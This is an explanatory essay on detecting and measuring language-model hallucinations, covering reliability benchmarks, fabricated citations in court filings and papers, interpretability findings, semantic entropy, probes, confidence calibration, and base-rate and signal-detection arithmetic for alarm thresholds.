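Most benchmarks count how often a model is right, which can hide errors that appear only on some attempts. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only 74% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this kind of unreliability, using 544 prompts that are simple for people. The prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt is a picture of coffee mugs with a question about how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Others involve counting, basic arithmetic or following a rule about symbols.

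The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and each solved every family of related prompts at least once. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and related versions, they passed only 85.8% of families on average. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with 92.4%, and GPT-6.2 Sol as the leaders, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The least consistent model's rate of solving families at least once was 80 points higher than its rate of solving them reliably.

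Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra's 7.6% failure rate therefore applies to easy questions that earlier models had sometimes failed, not to easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Many researchers would call miscounting mugs a perception error rather than a hallucination, but the user still gets a false statement. The results also show that a model can get a question wrong even when it is able to answer correctly, and some methods for flagging single answers rely on this inconsistency.

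### Have invented references disappeared?

Fabricated references were once the standard example of hallucination. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then using GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, though some other models still did.

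Queen and Zou of Stanford University retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and classed a finding as "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. They found that 22 had expired, including the finding that models fabricate citations, and another 17 had weakened.

For fabricated citations, a fifth of the original effect would be 11%, so the label alone doesn't prove that the problem has gone. The results for the best models are stronger evidence, and Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets them as showing a rate at or approaching zero.

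Queen and Zou classed two other problems, hallucinations in niche subjects and invented software package names, as weakened but not expired. Their citation test checks only whether a cited work exists, so it misses real sources cited for claims they do not support. On HalluHard, that error was more common than citing works that do not exist.

### Court filings and published papers

Records from actual use seem to contradict this improvement. The legal analyst Damien Charlotin keeps a catalogue of court decisions about filings that contained false material generated by AI. Fortune (2026) reported that it held 1,459 decisions by late May 2026. Such cases had risen from two or three a month, before Charlotin began the catalogue about a year earlier, to about five a day.

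Voss gives a later count of 1,598 by June, up from roughly 200 a year before, and mentions one sanctions order of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The two counts are consistent, since 139 more cases would take about four weeks at five a day. Voss describes the total as US cases but doesn't name the tracker. If it is Charlotin's, that description is too narrow, because his catalogue includes decisions from other countries. It also covers false material other than invented citations, so 1,598 is not a count of fake case names.

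Scientific papers show a similar rise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from collections including bioRxiv and PubMed Central. References to nonexistent works rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. In biomedical papers, the rate of fabricated references has grown more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Many of these references appear in review articles, which doctors' organisations use to write guidelines.

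The 146,932 invented references amount to about 0.13% of the 111 million that Zhao and colleagues checked. The share for 2025 must be higher, because the 111 million also include references from other years, but it would still be far below the 55% that Walters and Wilder found. The two figures measure different things, because the audit includes references that people wrote without AI and misses every fake that an author or editor removed before publication.

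Recorded errors can increase even as models improve. If ten times as many lawyers use a chatbot and it invents citations 80% less often, the number of invented citations still doubles. Many people also use older or cheaper models than those at the top of a leaderboard. Errors are also recorded after a delay. A paper published in 2025 may contain text that a model wrote the year before, and a court may rule on a filing months after a lawyer drafted it.

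The court catalogue cannot give a rate per use, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. It also leaves out fakes that lawyers caught before filing, that nobody noticed, or that judges didn't mention in a decision. The growth in cases may partly reflect judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more carefully. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings, check every citation in them, and find out which lawyers had used a language model and which model they had used.

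## Can a language model's guesses be detected?

Checking a model's claims against outside sources is slow because each claim needs its own search. It would be faster to detect guesses from the model's internal activity or from the way its answers vary, and researchers have found useful signals in both. But a detector that relies on these signals is itself a classifier, so it misses some hallucinations and flags some true statements.

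### How a familiar name can produce an invented answer

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answers or declines a question. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that respond to particular things such as sports or first names, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others.

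Researchers tested whether a model would name a sport for Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about. When given the start of a sentence to complete, outside the chat format, the model wrote that Batkin played pickleball. In a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a person. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in every chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

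The researchers tested this account by changing the strength of the features. When they boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The same mechanism may explain some hallucinations, in which a name is familiar to the model but the model doesn't have the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. It declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, who is less famous. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer about him as well.

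The evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and some of the tests failed. Boosting the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the effects required changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found similar features in three small open models, two from the Gemma 2 family and one from Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones.

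Ferrando and colleagues then asked the smallest Gemma chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100%, while boosting the "known" feature lowered them only slightly. Removing the "unknown" feature from the model's weights cut refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers had found these features in the base model, before post-training, so post-training probably reused an existing mechanism.

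They also looked for features that could predict a wrong answer before the model gave it. The best feature in a small Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.732. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Why a model answers an unanswerable question

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions included some with no known answer and others whose supporting document lacked a necessary fact. Before each model produced any text, they compared its scores for possible first tokens:

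$$\Delta = \max_{t \in C} z_t - \max_{t \in A} z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the raw score of token $t$, $A$ contains tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and $C$ contains all the others. A $\Delta$ of zero or more indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

$\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones (average AUROC 0.811), so the models carried information about which questions they could not answer. But $\Delta$ was zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

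To find the parts of the model responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to every attention head and MLP sublayer, the models' two main building blocks. An algorithm set the dials to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. It then continued in two separate runs, one with pressure to turn every dial up and the other with pressure to turn every dial down. Components that stayed on despite the downward pressure counted as promoting an answer, and those that stayed off despite the upward pressure counted as promoting abstention. The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components. The answer-promoting components tended to act in earlier layers than the abstention-promoting ones, which were often too weak to reverse the result.

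Amplifying the components that promote abstention up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. This is much the same trade-off as moving a classifier's threshold. A small network trained to use all the components together raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points, to 81.4%, and cut the share of answerable questions declined to 12.7%. A similar network that used randomly chosen components made about 69% of decisions correctly, no better than the models alone.

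The labels "answer-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" are a simplification. Removing the answer-promoting components switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining, although the label implies that removing them would make the models abstain more. These components seem to both push the models to answer and help them tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

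In Anthropic's account, the model refuses by default, whereas in these ten models the push to answer builds up first. The difference may come from the models or from the questions, since Anthropic studied unfamiliar names and many of the questions here came with an incomplete document. Nguyen and colleagues leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the invented Karpathy paper.

### Semantic entropy

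A detector can also work from the outside, by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure variation in meaning instead of wording. One of their examples asks for the target of the drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes answered G12D. With ten answers, the method works as follows:

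1. The system asks the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. A language model compares the answers in the context of the question. If two answers each imply the other, they go into the same group. "G12C" and "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" would therefore go together.
3. The system computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

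$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the ten answers in group $c$. Suppose six answers give G12C, three give G12D and one names a different protein. The entropy is then −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Other invented results compare as follows:

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
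| 10 × G12C | 0 | No |
| 9 × G12C, 1 × G12D | 0.33 | No |
| 6 × G12C, 3 × G12D, 1 × another protein | 0.90 | Yes |
| Ten different proteins | 2.30 | Yes |
| 10 × G12D | 0 | No |

This version counts answers, while the main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well, and it can be used when a model's probabilities aren't available.

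Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. It needs no examples of hallucinations to train on, which is an advantage on new subjects. It takes roughly ten times the computing power of a single answer, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the Oxford research group OATML's own summary.

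The grouping step can also cause errors. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998. The system put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. OATML describes a case of the opposite error, in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question where the difference mattered.

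### Errors that a model repeats every time

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of semantic entropy. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of zero, as if it had been right every time. Farquhar acknowledged this in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA has the same weakness.

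In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It can fall below chance (0.5) because a model's correct answers vary a little in meaning, while self-consistent errors by definition don't.

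Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models from 2024, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors, and sometimes slightly more. If this pattern continues in newer models, semantic entropy will detect a shrinking share of their errors. Kelly and colleagues found in 2026 that leading models still get easy questions right on some attempts and wrong on others, so some variation remains.

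Semantic entropy also did poorly on the unanswerable questions in the commit-abstain study, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. An incomplete document might suggest the same wrong answer every time.

### Probes that read internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model while it processes text. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

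where $h$ is the list of internal numbers at one token, $w$ and $b$ are set during training, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. It requires labelled examples of true and false statements to train on, but afterwards it adds almost no computation and can flag an error as the model writes it.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Their best version also makes small adjustments to the language model's own weights. For Llama-3.3-70B, it compared with semantic entropy as follows:

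| Test | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Best probe, AUROC | Hallucinations caught at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.88 | 65% |

The mathematics result is surprising because the training labels covered only invented names and other details. A probe's AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text from models other than the one it was trained on. These probes aren't meant to detect false relationships between real things, so they may well miss a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support.

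Some high detection scores are misleading. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets put both the correct and the hallucinated answer into the prompt, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the answers' wording had an AUROC of 0.98 without using a model's internal states. The probes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) scored at least 0.997 on questions from HaluEval, but this is weak evidence that they detect hallucination. Their scores of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA are more informative, because wording alone reaches only 0.69 there.

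In the other two datasets, models wrote their answers freely. On HaluBench, two kinds of trained probe reached 0.91, while methods that learn without labelled examples stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to a supplied source, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

*Grounding Probes* (2026), however, reports AUROCs of 0.858 to 0.934 on RAGTruth, for text from six models. Its probes read the internal activity of a second model that processes the finished text. More training data may also have helped. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth examples in total, whereas *Grounding Probes* used 2,514 source texts, each with answers from all six models.

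Probes have more trouble with new kinds of questions. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that probes trained on two question sets did not transfer reliably to a third. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Detectors can also perform worse on answers from a different model. A detector in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), trained on mathematics answers from GPT-4o-mini, worked well on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku but less well on those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A probe with a high published score therefore needs testing again before it is used for a different task.

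### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to detect a guess is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. As with a classifier's reject option, the ranking of the answers matters more than the exact numbers, so the method fails if every answer gets nearly the same number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of the models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than their stated confidence did.

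Newer and larger models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its confidence ratings fell between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room to set a threshold for filtering out guesses. Claude Fable 5's ratings were more spread out and close to calibrated, though it was mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

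*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Larger models did better within each generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which was the worst in the study and worse than Google's previous generation.

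Models can also badly misjudge how likely they are to succeed at a task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model to estimate its chance of resolving each of a set of mathematical conjectures, then had it try 87 of them. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%, or about nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The conjectures it resolved tended to be ones it had rated highly, so the estimates could still help someone choose which to try first.

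### Using a second model

A second model can catch errors that the first keeps repeating, called self-consistent errors, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues therefore combined a probe on the model that wrote the answer with a probe on a second model that read it. This raised AUROCs on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. A larger second model from a different family helped most.

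The second model can also act as a judge. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models judged whether a text was faithful to its source and stated their confidence in the verdict. The newer models' verdicts matched their stated confidence better, which makes the confidence more usable, but a verdict can match the stated confidence and still be wrong.

A judge with web search still makes errors. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with search to label the training data for their probes. To check its accuracy, they inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The judge caught 729 of 904 errors, or 80.6%, but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged names, dates and other details. The researchers trained the probes on these imperfect labels and tested them against labels of the same kind, so some of a probe's apparent false alarms may be real hallucinations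 that the judge missed.

### True statements flagged as false

A 10% false positive rate is high for a long answer. If an answer contains 20 correct names and dates and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A system that withheld every flagged answer would withhold most entirely correct answers of this length.

Obeso and colleagues tried withholding answers on SimpleQA, where each answer is short. Without a detector, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When a probe replaced suspicious answers with "I don't know", the remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

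Combining methods can reduce misses without removing the false alarms. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient with an automatic gate. The gate scores an answer from 0 to 1 on three measures: agreement between three attempts ($A$), stability when the question is reworded ($P$), and overlap with the words of the supplied document ($C$). It blocks the answer if

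$$1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

The main test put 50 questions, ten of them answerable, to three older OpenAI models. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never hallucinated, but each declined one of the ten answerable questions. The gate alone blocked none of the answerable questions, but it let through seven of the ten answers to questions whose sources contradicted each other. In those cases the model consistently used one source. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these answers are 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which give a score of 0.54, just under the threshold.

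The combined system eliminated hallucinations in both models on this test, but it still declined one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, that 10% could easily be much higher or lower in a larger test. A second test used 100 general-knowledge questions with no document, and the combined system abstained on 98% to 100% of them. This test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so it can't show how many correct answers the system blocked.

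A false alarm does less harm if the system responds with a web search instead of a refusal, which is one of the uses Farquhar and colleagues suggest for semantic entropy. The user may wait longer for a correct answer but can still get it.

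## When are most alarms false?

Suppose a scanner checks 100,000 bags, 100 of which hold a weapon. With a recall of 99%, it raises an alarm for 99 of those 100 bags. Its false positive rate is only 1%, but that amounts to 999 of the 99,900 harmless bags. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are correct, so the precision is 9%.

Bayes' rule gives the precision of any detector. Let $b$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate. Threats that set off an alarm make up a share $rb$ of all cases, and harmless items that set one off make up $f(1-b)$. The precision is therefore

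$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Most alarms are false whenever $f(1-b)$ is larger than $rb$. If threats are rare, $1-b$ is close to 1, so a detector with high recall needs a false positive rate below roughly the base rate itself. The same scanner performs very differently as weapons become rarer:

| Base rate | True alarms per 100,000 bags | False alarms | Precision |
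|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Hallucination detectors also give mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare, so the problem gets worse as language models improve. The best probe that Obeso and colleagues tested on long factual answers caught 72% of hallucinated details at a false positive rate of 10%. At those rates, if a model invents 30% of its names and dates, about 76% of the probe's flags are correct. If a better model invents only 2%, about 13% are correct.

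### Intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Its example is a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects about ten records. About 20 of the million records therefore come from attempted intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

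When intrusions are rare, even a detector that catches all of them needs an extremely low false positive rate. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises one false alarm a day alongside two true ones, so its precision is about 66%. Cutting recall to 70% lowers precision only to 58%. But if recall stays at 100% and the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day and precision drops to 2%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be.

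The intrusion figures are assumptions, and Axelsson says real ones are hard to get. The calculation also fits less well for systems that look for any unusual behaviour, because they may be trying to spot a stolen account, which could leave traces in many events instead of one. Still, the base rate is unlikely to rise enough to help, because faster computers write more log records and intrusions probably don't increase as quickly.

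In the university lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, Beznosov (2012) concludes from Axelsson's paper that engineers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect, not with the number of false alarms that could have occurred. For example, it is more useful to know that a system raises fifty false alarms per intrusion than that it raises one per thousand events, even though the second figure sounds better.

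### When is an alarm worth raising?

A low precision doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong, because a missed weapon may do far more harm than an unnecessary bag search. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a bag has probability $p$ of holding a weapon, raising the alarm costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average and staying silent costs $p\,C_{FN}$. The alarm is the cheaper choice if

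$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

This is a simple case of a rule in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which also allows correct decisions to have costs or benefits. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to refuse a credit card payment of $x$ dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance to the customer, approving a fraudulent one costs $x$, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of $x$. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 3.8%, so many of the large payments it refuses will be legitimate.

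The rule for answering under a penalty has the same form as the alarm rule. A wrong answer is a false alarm and loses $L$ points, while abstaining when the answer would have been right is a miss and loses 1 point. Putting these losses into the alarm rule gives the same threshold as before, $L/(1+L)$. In practice, the thresholds for answering and for raising an alarm differ because the relative losses usually differ. With a penalty of 9, a chatbot should be 90% sure before it answers. If a missed weapon is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a scanner should raise the alarm when the probability of a weapon reaches 10%.

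For the scanner that raises 99 true and 999 false alarms, two cost ratios lead to opposite decisions:

- **A miss costs as much as 100 false alarms.** Without the scanner, the 100 missed weapons cost the equivalent of 10,000 false alarms. With it, the cost is 999 for the false alarms and 100 for the one missed weapon, or 1,099 in total. The scanner is well worth using, even though 91% of its alarms are false.
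- **A miss costs as much as 5 false alarms.** Without the scanner, the cost is 500. With it, the cost is 999 plus 5, or 1,004, so it would be cheaper to switch the scanner off than to search every bag it flags.

Evolutionary psychologists use much the same arithmetic to explain why people see threats that are not there.

The rule needs the probability of a threat at the base rate where the detector operates, and a classifier's confidence may reflect a very different one. Developers often train on a set with many more threats than occur in use. Suppose half the training images show a weapon, and the classifier is calibrated for that mixture. If $p$ is its stated probability, $b$ the base rate in training and $b'$ the base rate in use, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

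$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

A bag that scores 99% in training conditions has only a 9% probability of holding a weapon if one bag in 1,000 holds one. Elkan proves an equivalent formula. The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, so weapons and harmless bags still look the same as they did in training. A new camera or a new kind of snack packet would break that assumption.

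### Separating sensitivity from bias

An operator can use the scanner as it is, switch it off, or move its threshold. Signal detection theory describes what happens when the threshold moves. Psychologists and statisticians developed its modern form in the 1950s. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the idea back to Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century work on how people judge weights.

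The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence, such as a classifier's score. Bags with weapons tend to score higher than harmless ones, but scores vary within each group, so the two distributions overlap. In the simplest version, both are normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

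Two numbers then describe the observer. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive $c$ means that the observer is reluctant to say "yes", and a negative $c$ means that it says "yes" readily. Both can be calculated from the hit rate $H$, which is the same as recall, and the false-alarm rate $F$, which is the false positive rate:

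$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) = 1.28$. For a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, $d'$ is 1.28 − (−0.52), or 1.81 before rounding, and $c$ is −½(1.28 − 0.52), or −0.38. The table compares it with two others on a test in which half the bags hold a weapon:

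| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 70% | 10% | 80% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| C | 98% | 38% | 80% | 2.36 | −0.87 |

Detectors A and B are equally good at telling weapons from harmless bags, but A raises alarms much more readily. Detector C is better than both at telling them apart, but its accuracy is the same because its threshold is too low for this test. Moving C's threshold to the midpoint would raise its accuracy to 88%. Accuracy can also differ between people who are equally good at a task. Wixted describes two people in a memory test who score 84% and 74% but have the same $d'$ of about 2, because the second person says "I've seen this face" too often.

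A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. A and B are two points on one curve, and C lies on a higher one. The area under the curve (AUROC) therefore reflects a hallucination detector's sensitivity, regardless of its threshold.

Under the equal-width assumption, Bayes' rule and the cost rule together give the best criterion:

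$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{1-b}{b} \cdot \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}\right)$$

The scanner with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a $d'$ of 4.65 and a $c$ of 0. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, that threshold is best only if a miss costs as much as 999 false alarms. Other costs call for a higher one:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best $c$ | Weapons caught, of 100 | False alarms | Precision | Total cost |
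|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.14 | 88 | 26 | 77% | 85 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 97 | 239 | 29% | 574 |
| 999 | 0 | 99 | 999 | 9% | 1,998 |

If a miss is as bad as 5 false alarms, raising the threshold of the scanner that seemed worse than no scanner reduces the total harm from 500 to 85, measured in false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold still produces more than twice as many false alarms as true ones. So most alarms can be false even at the best threshold, but the original threshold would have been too low in both cases.

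These gains depend on the scanner's very high sensitivity. If detector A or B had to reach 50% precision at this base rate, it would catch fewer than 1% of the weapons. The figures also depend on the far ends of the bell curves, where real scores are least likely to follow the theory. A few kinds of harmless object that look very much like guns could produce many more false alarms than the formula predicts.

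### When people stop heeding alarms

The cost rule assumes that someone acts on every alarm. People who get mostly false alarms may start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. If they do, a weapon can get through even when the scanner detects it.

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. If staff check every alarm, the best threshold catches 97 weapons, and the stricter one in the table's top row catches 88. But if staff check only 80% of the alarms at the looser threshold, they find about 77 weapons, 11 fewer than if they checked every alarm at the stricter one. The looser threshold loses its advantage once staff skip more than about 9% of its alarms. A designer who ignores how staff respond to alarms will therefore set the threshold too low.

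How quickly people lose trust is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson also cites advice to burglars from 1948 to attempt a break-in while a building is in normal use, because staff accustomed to false alarms will be less likely to respond. The 50% figure shouldn't serve as a general limit, because people may well tolerate more false alarms if checking each one takes a few seconds than if each one means evacuating a school.

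When few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes policies based on waiting before responding.

Another option is to test the flagged bags again. If a second scanner has the same error rates as the first, and the two scanners' errors are independent, about 98 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. Precision rises from 9% to 91%, but the second scanner misses one more weapon. Independence is hard to achieve, however. An object shaped like a gun may set off both scanners, and a person who has seen ten harmless bags in a row may not examine the eleventh carefully.

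### Language models as observers

Researchers have begun to measure the sensitivity and bias of language models in the same way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports two models with nearly equal accuracy but opposite biases on When2Call, a test of whether a model calls an external tool, such as a search function, when it should. Gemma-2-9b was 65% accurate and Phi-3.5-mini 64%, averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

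Judged by accuracy alone, both models would seem to need the same remedy, although one needs to act more and the other less. Dong and colleagues also trained four other models to act more readily, without a statistically significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy generally rose on tests where a model had been too reluctant to act, and fell or stayed level where it had been too ready.

#### Changing the temperature

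Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether the temperature setting works as a criterion. Here temperature applies to the scores of possible next words, so raising it makes unlikely words more common. Cacioli preregistered the hypothesis that temperature would shift the criterion without changing sensitivity, as payments for hits or penalties for false alarms do in experiments with people.

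Three small models, two versions of Llama-3-8B and one of Mistral-7B, answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. Correct answers counted as signal and wrong ones as noise. The test measured how well the average log-probability of the words in a model's answer separated the two.

The hypothesis failed because raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the criterion as predicted but also raised the AUROC, by 0.07 to 0.15. The higher AUROC didn't mean that the models knew more, since on one question set the accuracy of the Llama model without instruction training fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Cacioli explains that temperature changes the answer itself, whereas a person in a hearing test hears the same tone whatever the reward for a hit. Engineers therefore can't use temperature to adjust only how cautious a model is.

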